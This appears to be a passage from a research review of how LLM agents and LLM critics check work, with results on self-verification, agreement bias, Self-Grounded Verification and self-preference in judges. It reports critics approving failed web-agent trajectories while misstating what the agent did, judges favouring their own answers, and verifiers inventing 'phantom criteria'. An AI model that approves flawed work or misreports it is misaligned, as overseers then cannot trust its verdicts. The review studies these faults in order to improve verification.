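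The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA depended on access to the correct answers, as Huang and colleagues objected, but its gains on HumanEval didn't. On HumanEval the model wrote its own tests, and running the program on them gave it evidence it couldn't have produced by rereading its work. Huang and colleagues also count test results as outside feedback. The negative findings therefore apply to models of 2023 and 2024 that reviewed their reasoning without new evidence.

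### Reflecting at every step or only sometimes

Frequent reflection might be more useful for agents because they receive new evidence after every action. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web and working with files. A reflection model summarised the attempt so far and added its summary to the agent's prompt, either at every step or only when another model scored the current step below a threshold.

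| When the agent reflects | Success | Tasks gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.8% | – |
| At every step | 55.2% | −1 |
| Score below 8 | 53.3% | −4 |
| Score below 5 | 52.1% | −6 |
| Score below 2 | 56.4% | +1 |

The paper concludes that knowing when to reflect is the key, and recommends reflecting only at the worst steps. This is plausible, since fewer interruptions leave fewer chances to spoil a good attempt, but the evidence for it is a single task. Success also doesn't fall steadily as reflection becomes more frequent, since reflecting at every step beat both intermediate settings. It gained three of the easiest tasks and two of the hardest, and lost six in the middle group, which could be chance.

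Choosing the best of four finished attempts solved 63.0% of the same tasks, twelve more than a single attempt. It takes about four times as much agent work, but no form of reflection solved nearly as many tasks.

A low score from a model is a weak reason to interrupt an agent if the score is often wrong. A failed command or test is a better reason, and agents that work in a terminal can run commands and tests at any time.

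### How well terminal agents check themselves

In September 2026, Luo, Wei and colleagues reported in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* on how ten agents check their own work. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. All ten used the same simple setup, which didn't instruct them to test their work.

For each trajectory, three language models marked when the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and whether the first round of checks revealed an error. Luo and colleagues then started a fresh container, replayed the agent's commands up to the first complete solution, and ran the official tests. They could then compare the agent's own check with the official test result for the same solution. The replay worked for 98% of the trajectories they submitted, but the marking was less reliable. On 20 trajectories that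 people had reviewed, the three models were right 77% to 87% of the time.

In one task, the agent had to complete and compile a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It filled in the gaps and ran the compiler, which reported an error on one line. The agent worked out that it had misapplied an assumption there and rewrote the line, and the proof then compiled. The first version failed the official tests and the last version passed them.

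Averaged over the ten agents, the results were:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check reveals an error | 61.43% |
| Reported errors that are real | 92.65% |
| Correct solutions that pass the check | 90.25% |
| Solutions that pass the check and are correct | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repairs | 49.36% |

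The agents almost always ran the check, but it missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and the agents failed to repair half of the errors it found.

The agent's own check passes about 90% of correct solutions (its TPR) and about 39% of incorrect ones (its FPR). A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.3. Because only 31.9% of first solutions were correct, one that passes is still correct only about half the time. A reported error is stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that the solution is wrong by about six. An agent is therefore usually right to act on a reported error, but has little reason to stop because a solution passed.

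Stronger agents were not better at every stage.

| Agent | First solution correct | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Correct after a pass | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |

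GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than the small Qwen model did, but it repaired three times as large a share of the errors it detected. Its detection rate is probably lower because its first solutions contain fewer crude errors, which leaves errors that are harder to expose with a quick test. Even for Opus, a third of the solutions that passed the first check were wrong.

### What the rise of 25 points includes

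Average success rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the attempt, and every agent gained at least 14 points. These results are far better than those of GPT-4 rereading its own answers, and they are good evidence that agents should keep working after they have a solution to submit.

It doesn't measure the effect of checking alone, because no comparison group continued without checks or knew in advance that it couldn't run any. An agent that expects to test a program may write a rougher first version than it would if it couldn't test, and the marking rules count that version as the first solution even if the agent calls it preliminary.

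Some of the rise may simply come from the agent finishing the task. The Coq task required a compiled file as well as the proof, so when the agent had written only the proof, the official tests would presumably have failed even if the proof was correct.

The detection figures cover only the first round of checks, while the rise reflects everything that followed. For GPT-5.5, repairs of errors found in the first round account for about 19 points of the 29-point rise. Most of the other 10 or so points must come from errors that the first round missed and the agent fixed later. The 51.52% is therefore not the share of final submissions that were correct.

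Luo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 across the ten agents between repair rate and final success. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because every repaired solution counts as a final success and stronger models are likely to do better on both measures.

### Training on a stronger model's checks

To improve a small agent, Luo and colleagues let it, the student, work until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same container with instructions to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. A common alternative is to train the small agent on complete trajectories from a stronger model, but in those the stronger model checks its own solutions, which contain different mistakes from those the small agent will make.

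They kept only successful trajectories and removed the instructions to the stronger model. They trained each student to reproduce the stronger model's part, using the student's own earlier work only as context. For comparison, they trained the same students on complete GLM-5.2 trajectories for the same tasks, with about 7,500 examples in each case.

| Student | Untrained | Complete trajectories | Checks of its own solutions |
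|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the new method scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than the untrained students and beat training on complete trajectories for all three students. On SWE-bench-style software repair, which the training tasks did not include, training on complete trajectories badly hurt performance, and the smallest student lost 26 points. The new method lowered that student's score by two points and raised the other two students' scores slightly.

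Better checking explains only part of the improvement. The students gained an average of 12.7 points on Terminal-Bench, and 5.5 of those points were already present in the first complete solution, although the students had trained only on what comes after it. The other 7.2 points came from later work. After training, the students turned a correct first solution into a wrong final one in fewer than 2% of attempts. The breakdown doesn't separate better detection of errors from better repair.

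Another experiment varied which model produced the solution that GLM-5.2 took over. The smallest student reached 33.3% after training on checks of its own solutions, 31.5% and 31.8% on checks of the two larger students' solutions, and 29.2% on checks of GLM-5.2's. The order supports the reasoning behind the method, but results varied by several points between runs, so the advantage of the student's own solutions over the other students' could be noise.

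## Critics that accept too many failed trajectories

The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied approved about 39% of their own wrong solutions on the first check. A separate critic that reads the whole trajectory can be just as lenient, even when the critic and the agent come from different developers. Andrade and colleagues call this *agreement bias*, a critic's tendency to approve flawed behaviour despite careful instructions and extra computation. A critic with this bias seldom rejects good work, but it accepts a large share of failures, regardless of which agent produced them.

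The study, first posted in 2025 and later revised, covers about 1,300 trajectories. Most come from VisualWebArena, where an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of 910 web tasks. The rest come from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in desktop programs. The agent there was UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in using graphical interfaces, and it completed 22%. Each critic read the full sequence of screenshots and actions and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as acceptance. The table shows some of the results over both benchmarks.

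| Critic | Successes accepted (TPR) | Failures rejected (TNR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 81% |

GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of successful trajectories, but it also accepted 60% of failed ones. Researchers often report only the first figure, called recall, even though a critic that accepted everything would have a recall of 100%. On OSWorld, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 99% of successful trajectories and 51% of failed ones. Because most trajectories there failed, only about 35% of those it accepted were successful. Its accuracy on OSWorld was 60%, while a critic that rejected every trajectory would have been right 78% of the time.

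Accuracy can also hide a critic's failure to reject bad work when most of the work is good. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate. This was not an agent task, but the judges showed the same tendency to accept bad work.

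### A purchase without a price comparison

In one VisualWebArena task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on its packaging from a given category. It searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart and stopped without comparing prices or checking out. The critic still wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching deodorant and "completed all necessary steps to achieve the objective".

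Nothing in the trajectory showed that the deodorant was the cheapest. The critic restated a condition of the task as a fact about the result. Its reasoning supported a wrong verdict, even though asking a critic to reason first is supposed to prevent careless judgments.

A critic may also identify the problem and accept the attempt anyway. In a similar task, the agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket and again took the first search result. Andrade and colleagues had a critic judge this attempt using Pan and colleagues' prompt for web tasks, which warns that an agent may skip a necessary sorting step. The critic wrote that the agent had not explicitly compared prices but had at least put a red blanket in the cart, and concluded, "I will mark this as a success."

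### Why more votes and other scales do not help

Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each trajectory eight times and took the most common verdict. This barely changed the share of failures that the critic rejected, which went from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Repeated verdicts also did little to help Iyengar's judges on competition mathematics.

Taking the majority of several verdicts helps only where the critic is more likely to be right than wrong. On failed VisualWebArena attempts, a single sampled verdict was right 48% of the time. Suppose the critic has a 70% chance of rejecting one failed attempt and a 30% chance of rejecting another. With a majority of nine verdicts, those chances become about 90% and 10%. The average stays at 50%, so the critic is more consistent but not more accurate. Repeated verdicts do tend to agree. *When the Judge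 Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in juries of Qwen3 judges on a text benchmark.

A critic can catch more failures if a minority of negative votes is enough to reject an attempt. When Andrade and colleagues used 605 labelled trajectories to set the share of favourable verdicts an attempt needed, the critic rejected 68% of failures, up from 40% under a simple majority, but its acceptance of successes fell from 93% to 77%. Jain and colleagues found a smaller effect across different models. A majority vote of their 14 judges rejected 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback that received at least four negative votes raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback. Both methods need labelled examples to set the threshold and many judgments of each piece of work.

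Changing the scoring scale did not solve the problem either. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including numerical scores, lists of true-or-false statements, and reordered options. On VisualWebArena, the critic rejected 36% of failures when it could choose only success or failure, compared with 47% when it could also choose "partial success". The middle option apparently lets the critic withhold approval without calling the attempt a failure. Finer scales brought no clear additional benefit, and critics rarely chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

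When the template asked for confidence from 1 to 10, the critic placed 74% of attempts in the top tenth of the scale. A statistical correction of these scores raised the share of failures rejected only from 37% to 40%. Such a correction can change what a score means, but it can't separate attempts that received the same score.

### Agreement bias without self-preference

Self-preference, a critic's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others, is a different fault from accepting too many failed trajectories and needs different tests. It is an unlikely explanation for the results of Andrade and colleagues. Their critics saw screenshots and the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, so the only prose they could recognise was what the agent typed into pages and its final answers. Critics from other model families also accepted too many failures. On VisualWebArena,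 GPT-4.1 Mini rejected only 31% of the Gemini agent's failures, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Andrade and colleagues also varied the agent while keeping the benchmark the same.

| Critic | Agent | Agent's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% | 63% |
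| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 93% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 85% | 42% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the same share of failures by an older Gemini model and by GPT-4o, which had similar success rates. It was more lenient with its own failures, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was also more lenient with the Gemini 2.5 agent than with GPT-4o, by almost as much. A more likely explanation than self-preference is that a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. Iyengar found the same pattern when using tests to judge short programs. The comparison doesn't match the agents' trajectories for quality, so it can't rule out some self-preference as well.

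The table also shows that the weaker critic was more lenient with both agents. This bias is therefore most likely when a small critic judges a large agent, which is also the cheapest arrangement for a developer.

Failures were harder to catch in short trajectories than in long ones. Across three critics on OSWorld, the share of failures rejected rose from 41% for attempts of up to ten steps to 89% for attempts of more than thirty. Only 2% of the longest attempts succeeded, and many of the others were obvious failures in which the agent, for instance, repeatedly opened irrelevant programs, so the higher rate doesn't mean that critics read long records better. A benchmark with many obvious failures makes a critic look more capable than it would be with a stronger agent.

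Andrade and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training. Models learn from human ratings, which may reward agreeable answers over true ones, and a model may fail to use information it has learned when the prompt frames the matter differently. They did not test either explanation directly, but the second suggests a remedy.

### Self-Grounded Verification

*Self-Grounded Verification* splits the judgment into two model calls. In the first, the critic receives the task and the opening screenshot, but not what the agent did, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives the whole trajectory and its own description, and gives its verdict.

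For the deodorant task, the first call listed steps that included sorting the results by price, checking the packaging for the word "killer" and going to the checkout. With this list in its prompt, the critic wrote that the agent had neither sorted the results nor confirmed the word on the packaging. It output "partial success", which counts as a rejection.

Gemini 2.5 Flash evidently already contained the information that finding the cheapest item involves comparing prices. Ablations of the method on VisualWebArena show that the order in which the critic receives information has the largest effect.

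| Procedure | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict with reasoning | 90% | 47% |
| Description and verdict in one response | 90% | 49% |
| Description first, in a separate call | 85% | 67% |
| The same, with a prompt written for the description | 84% | 71% |

A critic that can see the trajectory while it writes the description tends to fit the description to what the agent did. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found the same problem when building a critic for web tasks at Microsoft. When a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the attempt, the criteria followed the agent's behaviour, so the team had the model write the criteria from the task alone.

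The description doesn't have to come from a better model. With descriptions by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the critic still rejected 69% of failures. The ordinary critic, given a web search tool instead, rejected 44%. Stronger critics also improved. Over both benchmarks, GPT-5 rejected 87% of failures with the method and 78% without it, while the share of successes it accepted fell only from 86% to 85%.

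Part of the change is strictness, since the Gemini critic also accepted fewer successes, but it also became better at telling successes from failures. Out of 100 VisualWebArena attempts, about 47 succeed and 53 fail. The ordinary critic accepts 42 of the successes and 28 of the failures, for a precision of 60%. The grounded critic accepts 39 successes and 15 failures, for a precision of 72%. In the test with confidence scores, the chance that a successful attempt scored above a failed one, counting a tie as half, rose from 0.65 to 0.74, an improvement that a stricter threshold alone could not have produced.

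### Effects on the agent's success

Better verdicts are useful only if the agent can act on them, so Andrade and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to supervise agents while they worked. On VisualWebArena, the critic judged the attempt when the agent reported that it had finished. If the critic disagreed, it wrote feedback and the agent continued from where it was. On OSWorld, the critic also checked the attempt every five steps. In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to insert a hook into a base and hang a tool on it. An unfavourable verdict made the robot's control model replan its next movements.

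| Tasks completed | Agent alone | With ordinary critic | With grounded critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot manipulation | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The VisualWebArena result is the strongest, averaging three runs of 910 tasks. The agent and the critic were the same model, so the gain did not come from a more capable supervisor. In one task, the agent had chosen a suitable product that wasn't the cheapest, and the feedback led it to go back, sort the list and pick the right one. The ordinary critic usually approved the failed attempt, so the agent got no such feedback.

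On OSWorld, the grounded critic beat the ordinary one by only eight tasks, or about two percentage points before rounding. The three robot percentages come from 50 trials and correspond to 12, 8 and 16 completed tasks. Differences of four tasks could easily be chance, including the apparent harm from the ordinary critic. With that critic, the robot also completed at least one of the task's two parts more often than it did alone.

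Supervision with the grounded critic used 2.2 times as many tokens on VisualWebArena as the agent alone, and supervision with the ordinary critic used 1.5 times as many. Andrade and colleagues did not test whether the agent could have gained as much by using the same number of tokens for further attempts.

In another experiment, the agent retried VisualWebArena tasks as in Reflexion. Verdicts from the oracle raised its success rate by up to 21 points after three rounds. With the ordinary critic, the rate soon stopped rising because the agent does not correct attempts that the critic has approved. The grounded critic raised the rate by up to 10.4 points, about half the gain from the oracle. A language-model critic can therefore replace part of the outside signal that Reflexion's early results depended on.

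### The cost of a stricter critic

The grounded critic rejected 16% of the successful VisualWebArena attempts, compared with 10% for the ordinary critic. Those successes would have been lost if it had been filtering finished work. During supervision, the agent could continue after a wrong rejection and usually still ended with a correct result. The critic wrongly rejected a successful attempt in 7.4% of all tasks, but the attempt then turned into a failure in only 0.8% of all tasks. Correct rejections turned failures into successes in about 10% of tasks.

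In one harmless rejection, an agent looked up a boat's engine hours and gave the right answer from a list of advertisements. The critic told it first to search for the boat and then to open the advertisement, and the agent gave the same answer each time. In a harmful case, the user would have accepted a result from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the critic required the cheapest option across both states. The agent couldn't get back to the Ohio results to compare them and ran out of steps.

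Newer models are sometimes less lenient than the critics in the table at the start of this section. Rosset and colleagues ran two existing critics on 140 expert-labelled web trajectories, first with the critics' original models and then with GPT-5.2.

| Critic | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 24% | 45% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% |
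| WebJudge with o4-mini | 33% | 22% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% |

With GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, both existing critics accepted far fewer failed trajectories but rejected about half of the successful ones. If half the attempts succeed, and a correct result is again worth 1 and a wrong one −c, the expected value per attempt with WebVoyager's judge is 0.38 − 0.225c using GPT-4o and 0.28 − 0.05c using GPT-5.2. The stricter GPT-5.2 version is better once c exceeds about 0.57, so a developer would prefer it for purchases but perhaps not for collecting links that a person will check.

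Rosset and colleagues' *Universal Verifier* had lower error rates of both kinds than either existing critic with the same model. It writes separate criteria for each task, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, so that it doesn't miss a decisive moment in the middle of a long attempt. It gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. The 1% in the table is based on only about 60 failed trajectories. On a second set of 106 trajectories, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failures, while WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 accepted 28%.

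Written criteria can also make a critic too strict. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often invent requirements that the user never stated, which they call phantom criteria. Self-Grounded Verification carries the same risk, since the critic's description of how a task is usually done doesn't cover every acceptable way. Andrade and colleagues tell the critic to use this description selectively. *VeriCUA* sets a firmer rule, under which the instruction itself must justify every mandatory requirement and the critic uses what it learns about the application only to find evidence.

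Results for the baseline critic in *VeriCUA* suggest that a model can become stricter without getting better at telling successes from failures. Gemini 3 Flash, judging OSWorld attempts in a single pass, accepted 75% of successes and 27.9% of failures. In the study by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of successes and 37% of failures. In both cases, acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by about 2.6 or 2.7. The comparison is rough because the agents and inputs differed, but on these figures the newer critic's approval is no stronger evidence of success than the older one's, and the newer critic rejects many more correct attempts.

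### When the oracle is too lenient or too strict

Some of the grounded critic's apparent errors come from applying a different standard of success than the oracle, which checks only parts of the final state. In one VisualWebArena task, an agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes from a particular category. It bought the first search result for $6.99 without comparing prices, and the oracle counted this as a success. The grounded critic rejected the attempt because nothing in it showed that the print was the cheapest or belonged to the category. The benchmark counts that rejection as a mistake, but a user would have good reason not to rely on an agent that buys things without checking that they meet the request.

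A lenient oracle can also hide agreement bias. In another task, an agent correctly named the location of an item for sale without opening its advertisement or seeing the location on any other page. The ordinary critic approved the answer and wrongly said it came from the advertisement. Because the oracle also accepted the answer, this baseless approval counts in the critic's favour.

Other oracles were too strict. VisualWebArena's original oracles accepted only 58% of the attempts that people had labeled successful in a separate collection. Andrade and colleagues measured the critics against corrected versions, which accepted 92% of those attempts and none that people had labeled failures. Faulty oracle scripts are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement bias in their study.

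Human labels also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge web trajectories, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments, almost always from success to failure, after the critic pointed out a fault they had missed. Some may simply have deferred to the critic. But if most of the changes were justified, people who read a trajectory once also approve too many failures, and a critic that matches their first judgments will do the same.

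## Whether a critic favours its own work

Unlike agreement bias, *self-preference* benefits only the critic's own output. Its definition requires the compared outputs to be of equal quality because a critic can also score its own work higher when that work is better.

A critic may score its own answers higher because they are better. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), a comparison that ignores quality can falsely show self-bias when the other models write worse answers. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and another model's answers 7. If its answers are 0.8 points better on an independent measure, only 0.2 points remain to be explained. That remainder could arise because the critic scores predictable phrasing higher, whoever wrote it, or because the prompt labels one answer as the critic's own. The critic may also miss a mistake in its own answer because it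 makes the same mistake again when judging it.

### Recognition, familiarity and quality

The best-known early explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries of news articles and identify their own. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), the better models were at recognising their own text, the more they favoured it, in a roughly linear relation. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make a model's text both easier for it to recognise and more likely to get a high rating from it.

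Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different cause later in 2024. According to the summary in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), they found that critics give higher scores to text with low *perplexity*, which is text the model can predict well. A model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition. On this account, the critic needn't identify the author, and it would favour another model's answer just as much if the phrasing were equally predictable.

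Neither explanation settles whether the preference is a mistake. In 2025, Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics problems, short programs and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known. This let them separate justified preference, where the critic's own answer is better, from harmful preference, where it is worse. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but largely because their answers were better. Open-ended tasks have no known answer, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" from other models instead and measures how far the critic's scores for its own responses exceed them.

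A formula by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows how the two kinds of preference combine. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the critic's own answer is better, L the probability that it votes for its own answer in those cases, and H the probability that it does so when its answer is worse. The critic's votes for itself then exceed what it deserves by

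(1 − a)·H − a·(1 − L).

If a critic's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons (a = 0.6), and it votes for its own answer 90% of the time when that answer is better (L = 0.9) and 40% of the time when it is worse (H = 0.4), it gives itself undeserved votes in 16% of comparisons and denies itself deserved ones in 6%. Its net bias is 10 percentage points. But the formula also gives a bias of 20 points to a weak model whose answer is better only 30% of the time and which votes at random, so that L and H are both 0.5, even though random votes favour neither answer. H alone is misleading too, because this model votes for its own worse answers half the time without favouring them.

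### A control for hard questions

The coin-tosser is an extreme case of a common problem. A model gives wrong answers mostly to questions it finds hard, and on those questions it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control that kept the question and the correct answer but replaced the critic's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They count as self-preference only the votes the critic gives its own wrong answer beyond those it gives the other model's.

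On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one with an average probability of 65.4%. When the wrong answer to the same question came from another model, the average probability was about 42%, which is 23 percentage points lower. The table includes this and other results.

| Critic and task | Own inferior answer preferred | Surplus over another model's inferior answer |
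|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, short programs | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, short programs | 15.3% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The last row comes from one of the summary datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, which is the opposite of self-preference. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on GPT-5's judgments.

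Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, but this average covers large differences between models. On competition mathematics, the control reduced the preference by 98.8% on average, a simple mean over eleven models. The preference became slightly negative in seven of them, which offset the result for Qwen2.5 72B, where 20 of the original 54 points remained (on only 20 questions). The models that kept a surplus were generally the larger ones.

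The control doesn't show where the surplus comes from. A critic that wrongly judges C to be correct will prefer C to the right answer, but it may not prefer the other model's answer if that was B. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the critic. The results were consistent but less certain, which suggests that the critic's judgement of the answer isn't the whole explanation. Recognition and familiarity both remain possible, because the critic's own explanation is worded differently from the other model's. Having the critic reason in writing before it voted did not reliably reduce self-preference, and tended to increase it in the Qwen models.

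### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour their own answers to everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. These requests have no answer key, so the study compares answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, once in each order. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

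| Critic | Own answer chosen twice | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three scored close to zero. A model can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B nearly always voted by position, so it chose its own answer twice in only 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Among the 13 models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a worse one, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly disfavoured them, and three did neither.

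Llama 3.3 70B had one of the largest positive surpluses in the general-knowledge test but is well below zero here. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task and the measure as well as the model, so a developer can't rely on a single figure for each critic.

The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. They intend it to subtract a critic's general taste for certain styles, but their definition includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the critic votes consistently, whatever its taste, so a critic that likes and writes long answers will appear to favour itself. The matching is also rough, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the limit for calling two answers equal.

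In a larger experiment with image captions, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write 54,000 captions and score all of them. They adjusted for how strict each critic was and how well each writer's captions scored overall, and every model still gave its own captions higher scores than the critics gave them on average. Some models in the LLaVA family also favoured one another, perhaps because they share components and training data. However, the results are in units of the spread among critics, so a high value can correspond to a small difference in actual scores.

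### What a label does

Written text carries traces of its author, which makes it hard to separate style from quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using no model-written text. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Even without a writing style, the selections differed by model, and a simple statistical classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

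Without labels, some critics seemed to favour themselves strongly. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But most other critics also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each critic, and left out two critics that gave almost everything the same scores, the average advantage was 0.003 points. They also found no significant average advantage when they kept all ten critics and let the effect differ between them. The effect varied considerably between critics, however, so some models may again favour themselves while others do the reverse, leaving an average near zero.

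In the second experiment, the prompt labelled a selection either as the critic's own or as the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the critic's own. The selection's actual source had no significant effect on the score. Six of the ten critics both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

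Familiarity is an unlikely cause of the label effect, because the content was identical under both labels. The experiment is weaker evidence against familiarity in general. Its ready-made sentences remove most of what a critic could find familiar, so it can't show how critics respond to text they wrote themselves. When Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.1, so the label does not make every judgment more favourable.

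### From single answers to agent trajectories

Most of these experiments used short answers, captions or lists. Concluding from them that an agent's own model will make a poor critic of its trajectories requires several further assumptions.

Self-preference affects a system only if the critic model favours its own work, which not all models do, and if that preference extends from prose to trajectories. Trajectories consist largely of commands and their results. The results come from the environment, and many agents would issue the same commands, so a trajectory may contain fewer traces of its author per page than prose does. But an agent's written reasoning is in its own style, and its choice of actions may be as characteristic as the choice of story elements was. The preference must also be large compared with the differences in quality between attempts, and the system must use the critic's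 scores for a decision that the preference can change.

Whether the preference can change a decision depends on where the attempts come from. If three attempts by the critic's own model deserve 6.0, 7.1 and 7.5, and the critic adds 0.5 to each, the scores become 6.5, 7.6 and 8.0, and best-of-N still submits the third attempt. A uniform bonus can't change the order of attempts by a single agent, except at the top of the scale, where scores of 9.6 and 9.9 would both become 10 and tie.

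The same bonus can change a decision to accept or reject. With a pass mark of 7.8, none of the three attempts should pass, but the bonus lifts the third above the mark. In effect, the bonus lowers the pass mark. If the bonus raises the critic's TPR from 0.90 to 0.95 and its FPR from 0.20 to 0.30, and the agent succeeds half the time, precision falls from 82% to 76%. A developer can correct for the bonus by setting the pass mark on labelled attempts by the same agent. A pass mark set on another agent's attempts would be too low.

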